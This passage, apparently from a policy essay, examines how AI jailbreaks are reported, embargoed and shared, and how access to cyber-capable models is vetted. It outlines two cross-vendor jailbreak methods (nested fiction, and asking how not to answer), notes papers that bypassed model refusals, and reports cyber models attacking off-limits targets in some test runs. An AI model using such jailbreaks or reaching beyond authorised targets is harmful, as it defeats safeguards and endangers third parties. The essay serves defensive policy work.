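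In that last case, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The staff would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. A company can avoid this work by requiring more reliable attacks. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks but pays for some prompt injections, provided they work at least half the time. Five attempts are then nearly always enough to confirm a report. But the rule excludes an injection that works one time in ten, which would still be useful to an attacker who can target many users.

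Forms for reporting AI flaws often leave out details that would help developers. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

The developer then decides how serious the jailbreak is. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic grades answers on an internal scale and pays at its sole discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had a clearer threshold, because one prompt had to get answers to all five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI could still give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

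Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have a motive to grade reported flaws too low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Companies have a good reason to hide the exact questions, which could point an attacker towards the most useful information, but they could still publish the standard for a severe finding. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* observes that disputes over reported flaws usually depend on which side has more credibility, because neither offers much evidence that others can reproduce.

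### An embargo that never ends

Anthropic lets researchers who report a software flaw publish it at an agreed time, but it places tighter limits on members of its biology bounty. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss the test questions, the classifiers, the other members or any jailbreak, even a repaired one. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for its GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026, OpenAI turned that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward, but it still requires a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026).

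Participants receive harmful questions and special access to a model, which is a good reason to keep the prompts and dangerous answers secret. But this reason doesn't explain why a tester can't say, even in general terms a year after the repair, that a safeguard failed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow the agreements. Testers would still keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but they could describe their work once the developer had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. They could also inform governments and any other developer whose model has the same flaw.

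Anthropic already runs a similar channel. After the Fable 5 dispute, it opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a website that handles flaw reports for companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing, and report it to other developers. They attribute this openness to government pressure and would like the same terms for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Pressure probably mattered, but security researchers also expect to publish their findings, while biologists who work with dangerous agents are more used to secrecy.

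The Fable 5 channel doesn't pay, although Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Some bounties require strict confidentiality agreements, which some capable testers won't sign. One wrote on Hacker News that the GPT-5.5 bounty matched their interests but that the agreement was "a lot to ask".

### One flaw, many developers

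When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to repair its own. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025; VU#667211) describes two such jailbreaks. The first placed one fictional scenario inside another and worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The second began by asking the model how it should not answer and worked on seven of those eight. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording across services.

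CERT/CC, the intermediary that coordinates software repairs, notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave most of them 50 days and X only 17. The note includes a statement from one company, DeepSeek, which said it considered the first finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture, and that the model had made up the internal details it appeared to reveal. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak in one place but among the affected services in another.

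The note records that CERT/CC had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, but also that various companies had provided statements and altered their services. A reader can't tell which companies had made a repair. With ordinary software, users can usually check whether they have a fixed version, but a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone.

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, so the companies may not have thought it worth replying. But the case shows how coordination can fail when companies disagree about whether they have a flaw to repair.

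### The developers' reasons

OpenAI argues that model safety problems don't suit an ordinary bug bounty because they aren't separate bugs that someone can fix directly. Google gave more specific reasons in 2024. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but has trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

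The first reason is weak for the most serious cases, since a weapon built with a model's help can harm people outside the chat. The second explains why Google might not pay for jailbreaks, but not why it shouldn't offer a proper way to report them. The third is the hardest to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they know of, but this only partly answers it, since UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while OpenAI worked to block the earlier ones.

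OpenAI's bounties seem like a reasonable compromise. The company offers $50,000 for a single jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards across a set of questions, but it won't pay for every jailbreak. By concentrating on universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous fields, it avoids most trivial and duplicate reports.

Google hasn't gone that far. In the first year of its bounty for generative AI products, it received over 140 reports, and about one in six led to a change, a similar rate to its wider programme. But jailbreaks were out of scope, so we can't tell from this figure how many jailbreaks Google could have fixed. Google said it would consider including them and would give some researchers grants to study them. A year later, its new programme still excluded them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google tells researchers who report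 other flaws that "we buy bugs, not silence", which is a better publication policy than that of either biology bounty.

### Jailbreakers who publish at once

Many people who find jailbreaks have no interest in reporting them to developers. In *Assume Breach When Building AI Apps*, Bargury (2024) compares the online communities that break new models to video game players racing for the fastest time. In his account, these communities usually succeeded within minutes of a release and neither knew nor cared about responsible disclosure.

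Bargury, who co-founded the security company Zenity, doubts that disclosure would help even if everyone took part. Organisers of a public event at the 2023 Def Con hacker conference reportedly collected more than 17,000 jailbreaking conversations, but people kept finding jailbreaks just as quickly. He advises companies to assume that someone will jailbreak their AI applications, and to limit what those applications can do and monitor them.

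This is good advice for a company whose assistant can issue refunds, but it doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. Bargury was also writing in 2024, and testers have since needed hours to break some leading models, so fewer hobbyists can do it on the first day.

His argument does show that an embargo does little good for an easy jailbreak, because if hundreds of people can find it in an afternoon, one researcher's silence protects nobody for long. Private reporting is more useful for a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find, and only a few people need to cooperate for it to work. Better terms might persuade some of them, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X because the alternative is to sign away the right to discuss their findings.

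### The legal position of outside testers

Asking a model for forbidden answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even when the tester means to report the result. The developer could close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. OpenAI's safe harbour covers research on model problems if the research follows its rules, while Anthropic's covers research within its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a call from 34 specialists for stronger protection of outside researchers.

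In the United States, testers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research, or merely for breaking a website's terms of use. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so it less clearly covers someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. But a tester who used only their own account may not have accessed anything without permission.

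According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a June 2026 executive order directs the department to prioritise cases under the same law against criminals who use AI to break into computers. The order isn't aimed at good-faith testers, but someone who lets a jailbroken model attack a real system without its owner's permission would take a serious legal risk.

A 2013 EU directive requires every country to make unauthorised access to computer systems a crime. Each country defines the offence itself, so a tester's legal position varies across the EU. A second directive, NIS2, requires each country to appoint a team to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, but doesn't give researchers immunity. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a safe harbour. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators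 to whom they give access, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account has much less protection.

A company's safe harbour can't protect anyone from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that keeping sexual images of children as evidence, or sending them to the developer, may be illegal, even when the images are AI-generated. Few of the reporting systems they studied include instructions for researchers in that situation.

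### One report for every developer

Narrower agreements and a safe harbour would help people who report flaws to a single company. Three other proposals deal with flaws that affect many companies. FLARE-AI is a free online form for sending one report to several organisations. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers have agreed to share safety information. An independent clearinghouse would handle reports for the whole industry.

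| Proposal | Main benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Saves the researcher from filling in many forms | Can't make a recipient reply or repair anything |
| Frontier Model Forum | Lets companies warn one another under an existing agreement | Gives outsiders no way to see how much members share |
| Clearinghouse | Could grade reports, coordinate repairs and publish results | Needs funding and the developers' cooperation |

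Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws, after finding that the 12 existing reporting systems had little in common. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. FLARE-AI requires six answers and asks for up to 30, depending on the flaw. It then suggests which developers, agencies and databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them or downloads a copy without sending it. If the case involves sexual images of children, the form directs the researcher to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

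*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When the reporting system FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One of the organisations it connects to is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review reports, contact the affected companies and, where appropriate, give a flaw the same kind of public identifier that software flaws receive.

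Sending a working jailbreak to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which removes one target for thieves, but every recipient still has to keep its copy safe. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it may be safer to send the full method to one trusted organisation, which could test each developer's model and share only what the developer needs to repair it.

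The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could do this. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, the researcher could publish and collect a bounty funded by the developers, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how often each company's models failed and how long repairs took. Myers describes earlier talks between academic researchers and possible partners about a trial "Disclosure Coordination Center". The June 2026 executive order also creates an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but for software flaws, not jailbreaks.

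Developers would have to fund an organisation that might embarrass them, and it would hold material that criminals and hostile states would want to steal. Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is easier to start because the agreement already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. But this sharing can't help an outside researcher whose report a company has ignored.

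A clearinghouse couldn't force a company to reply either, but it could publish the fact that the company hadn't. CERT/CC did this in 2025 by recording each company from which it had received no statement. Barton-Cooper had no such record after writing to xAI, and ten months later he himself said publicly that the company hadn't replied.

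## What researchers release and who gets access

After reporting a flaw, a researcher still has to decide what to do with the tool that found it. They can publish all of it, keep it private, withhold the parts that would most help an attacker, or limit who may use those parts.

### Between full release and secrecy

Six arrangements fall short of full release:

| Choice | What a defender can still do | What an attacker loses |
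|---|---|---|
| Publish only the finding | Learn which safeguards fail and how often, and press for a repair | The method, unless the finding suggests it |
| Publish code without successful attacks | Search for weaknesses in their own model | Ready-made attacks |
| Delay release | Use everything once the delay ends | The chance to use the tool before a repair |
| Give copies on request | Run and adapt the tool, if the researcher agrees | Easy, anonymous access |
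| Let vetted people use it on the owner's servers | Run the tool, but not keep or alter it | A permanent copy, and the ability to work unobserved |
| Keep it internal | Benefit from whatever the owner repairs or reports | The tool, unless they steal or reinvent it |

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) publishes only its finding, that a model's resistance to jailbreaks varies with its operating conditions. The researchers used existing attacks and released nothing that would make misuse easier. Developers can respond by testing their models under more conditions. Withholding the method works less well for a discovery like the refusal direction, because a skilled reader can learn from the finding itself what to attack.

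Researchers who release their attack code but withhold the successful prompts may do little to protect a hosted model. The developer can block a published prompt, but anyone with the code can keep finding new ones. It may therefore be safer to publish prompts that no longer work and withhold the code. With an open-weight model, both the prompts and the code can remain useful to attackers.

Researchers can delay publishing the details of a flaw and still prove later what they found. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software flaws, and described some that developers had already patched. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, and promised in *Project Glasswing* (2026) to release the details after a fix. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can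 recompute it to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. A researcher could do the same with a jailbreak, although waiting is of little use if no repair is coming.

If researchers share a tool on request, someone has to judge the requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to share its flaw-finding tools with trusted security teams that ask. A large company can check who is asking, but a university team may have only an email and a plausible explanation to judge by. It also can't take back a copy it has sent. Running the tool on its owner's servers avoids that problem, but defenders then have to reveal their systems' weaknesses to the owner.

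Keeping a tool internal, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, gives attackers the least help, but it also prevents other developers from testing their models with it.

### What 54 papers on hacking agents released

Researchers who build AI agents for hacking face similar choices. These agents mostly attack ordinary software, but anyone who obtains one can use it against a new target. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how 54 papers on such agents dealt with possible misuse.

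Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. To find papers that Scopus had missed, they looked at work citing two influential early papers and added 19 of 186 candidates. Each paper had to present an agent that uses a language model to choose and carry out attacks, and report results from running it. They left out benchmarks and chatbots that only give advice.

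Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven points, drawn mainly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models also coded the papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reported | Number of papers |
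|---|---|
| Precautions to protect the experiment | 49 |
| Recognition that others could misuse the agent | 31 |
| Release of source code or full attack prompts | 27 |
| A separate ethics section | 20 |
| At least general advice for defenders, or a specific countermeasure | 18 |
| A specific countermeasure | 8 |

A specific countermeasure meant disclosing a flaw or a bypass to the company concerned, withholding code or limiting access to it for security reasons, or advising defenders on how to stop AI agents in particular. Only seven of the 31 papers that recognised possible misuse reported one. An eighth paper reported a specific countermeasure but didn't mention misuse.

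Nearly all the papers described precautions such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These protect the laboratory, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

Researchers in nine papers bypassed a language model's refusals so that their agent would work, and none of the papers mentions telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think researchers now treat such bypasses as a by-product of building an agent. Poor channels for reporting jailbreaks probably made disclosure less likely.

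Recognising the danger seems to have affected what researchers wrote more than what they did. Among papers that mentioned misuse, 52% gave general advice or took a specific countermeasure, compared with 9% of the others. Only 23% and 4% took a specific countermeasure, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 mentioned misuse, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither, perhaps because researchers feel a greater need to discuss the danger when they publish the tool. Readers therefore can't assume that researchers who included an ethics statement held anything back.

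Conference rules may not change this. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, two of the six conferences, now require an ethics section, and all six can reject papers that break their rules. But USENIX accepts a list of risks that the researchers haven't reduced, so a paper could comply without protecting anyone. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about disclosure and help for defenders. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) propose a structured assessment that covers whether a release can be reversed and how easily others could deploy the tool.

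Happe and Cito's study measures what researchers reported, so it misses anyone who warned a company without mentioning it in the paper. Withholding code counted as a countermeasure only if the paper gave security as the reason, and 23 papers didn't mention whether their code was available. If all 23 withheld it for safety and general advice counts as a countermeasure, the total rises to 38 papers, which is Happe and Cito's most generous count. Five of the 54 papers are Happe and Cito's own, which makes independent classification of the papers more desirable. These doubts matter less for the 27 papers that released code or prompts, of which only four reported a specific countermeasure.

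### Open collections of attacks

Some researchers publish successful attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public collection of working jailbreak prompts, with the models' answers and the number of attempts each attack took. Many earlier papers had withheld their prompts, which made it hard to reproduce their results or compare defences. Chao and colleagues also thought developers could use the collection for adversarial training. They told leading AI companies about their results before publishing.

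The collection probably gave attackers little help at first, because its prompts came from known methods such as GCG and from a website where people had shared jailbreaks. But Chao and colleagues meant it to grow as researchers submitted better attacks, so later additions may not be as safe as the first prompts.

JailbreakBench also contains 100 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a plan for a fake charity is matched with a question about businesses that have illegally misused donations. A defence that blocks both is too strict. Two months after the first release, Chao and colleagues named two papers that had used the jailbreaks and several others that had used the requests, including the one by Arditi and colleagues. Much of the early benefit to researchers therefore came from material that would barely help an attacker.

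People who can't design their own attacks can use free testing tools. NVIDIA's garak sends a model a library of test attacks, called probes, and checks its answers for failures. Microsoft's PyRIT, public since 2024, can also use one language model to write and revise attacks on another. A small company can use these tools to find out whether known attacks work on its chatbot before customers do, though a chatbot that passes the tests may still be vulnerable to attacks adapted to its defences. Criminals can run the tools too, but they gain less from attacks that are already public.

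### Mozilla's public and private probes

In 2026, Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, released a free scanner built on garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes covering 35 families of weakness, plus six from the team's bug bounty that had all worked against AI systems in real use. Companies that pay for a managed version get nearly 500 more probes from the bounty before the techniques become public.

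With early warning, a customer such as a bank could learn that a new technique works on its assistant, then add a filter or stop the assistant from making payments. If Mozilla published all the probes at once, criminals would get hundreds of recent techniques while many companies were still working out how to respond. The income may also help pay the researchers who find the techniques.

But a hospital that can't afford the service may be vulnerable to the same techniques without knowing it. Withholding a probe protects the hospital only until an attacker discovers the technique independently. The model's developer could protect both the bank and the hospital by repairing the flaw, so selling early warnings is easier to justify if the developer already knows about it. Mozilla's announcement doesn't state how long a probe stays exclusive or how the company checks its customers.

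Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". The same argument supports publishing the private probes as soon as developers have repaired the flaws. Mozilla promises to release more over time. It also offers companies free security assessments, in which it could run the undisclosed probes and report only which ones succeeded. This would warn organisations that can't pay, without releasing the attacks.

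### Who can use Anthropic's cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI use vetting to control access to models with strong hacking skills, which defenders and criminals may want for the same tasks.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In May, Anthropic changed its rules so that partners could share the flaws they found with regulators and the public (Quartz, 2026). It added about 150 organisations in June.

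In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new classifiers about a week later.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers:

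| Tier | Who can qualify | What Anthropic unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, and security testing firms | Authorised break-in attempts and simulated attacks |
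| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and aircraft controls | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks |

Defense applicants should hear back within days, while a Red Team review may take weeks. Anthropic still blocks Red Team members from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

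Independent researchers are most clearly at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* lets them, including bug bounty hunters, apply for Defense Access, but they can't get Red Team Access however good their record is. Newcomers to the field may not have the record that even Defense Access requires. Anthropic also vets members of the top tier together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, so an electricity company outside the US may depend on the US government for access.

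Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can keep checking for misuse after granting access. Some organisations can't share sensitive security work with an outside company. Anthropic makes exceptions for some of them and plans to let eligible companies keep the data in storage they control.

### OpenAI's two levels of access

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of its Daybreak initiative. It expanded the programme in August 2026, when many defenders were complaining that leading models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

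Approved users of the first level, Daybreak Blue, get GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares both levels with ordinary Sol on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login system or combining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

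The small difference between ordinary and Blue access shows that removing the outer safeguards isn't enough for this work, because the model itself still refuses. But OpenAI designed Blue for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins, where users may lose little without Red. In a test of finding and reporting flaws, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, probably because the specialised model sometimes wrote less detailed reports.

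Individuals and organisations can apply for both levels. Individuals must pass a government ID check, and since September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also prohibits users from reselling access or building it into a product for customers. A security company can use the model to test a client's network with permission, but it can't let the client use the model through its software. Small businesses that rely on such products may therefore not benefit even if their supplier qualifies. The programme's terms for organisations let OpenAI suspend access at its discretion and make customers liable for certain costs if someone uses their credentials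 in breach of the rules. A small firm may hesitate to accept that risk.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest specialised model. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company released it in November to a select group of Red customers, and that the rest would get access over the following weeks. By default, requests through OpenAI's API must come from approved networks. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

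### Evidence that vetting works

Vetting should help defenders and keep attackers out. The published results are much more informative about the help to defenders.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without approved access, safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and safeguards stopped the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 attempts. Because approved access lets a user do more, it also makes an approved account more attractive to a criminal.

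Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because its data comes from a survey of only some partners. These figures count flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic says finding flaws is becoming less of a bottleneck than checking them, patching them and installing the fixes.

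The repairs also have to be made in time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. To judge the benefit of this head start, outsiders would need to know how many serious flaws Glasswing's partners had repaired before attackers could find them with other models. In a smaller example that does include repairs, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, many of which Mozilla has already fixed.

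These figures don't measure how often vetted users misused a model. A better test would track how many approved accounts the companies later suspended for misuse and how many honest applicants they turned away. US officials reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had used Mythos when only vetted organisations were supposed to have it, which already gives some reason to doubt the vetting. If they were right, the group might have fooled the vetting or used somebody else's account.

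Checking identities does little good if users can share their accounts. Trim, the criminal who built a hacking product around Claude, bought access from an unofficial reseller for $4. Passkeys and approved networks make accounts harder to share, though an employee of an approved company could still misuse the model. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

A model can also attack something it shouldn't when its user is honest. OpenAI tested this by giving its models a difficult task alongside easy targets that were off limits. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked a forbidden target in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. Adding the instructions reduced GPT-6 Cyber's rate to zero in the test. Identity checks can't prevent this, so even trusted users need limits on which systems the model can reach.
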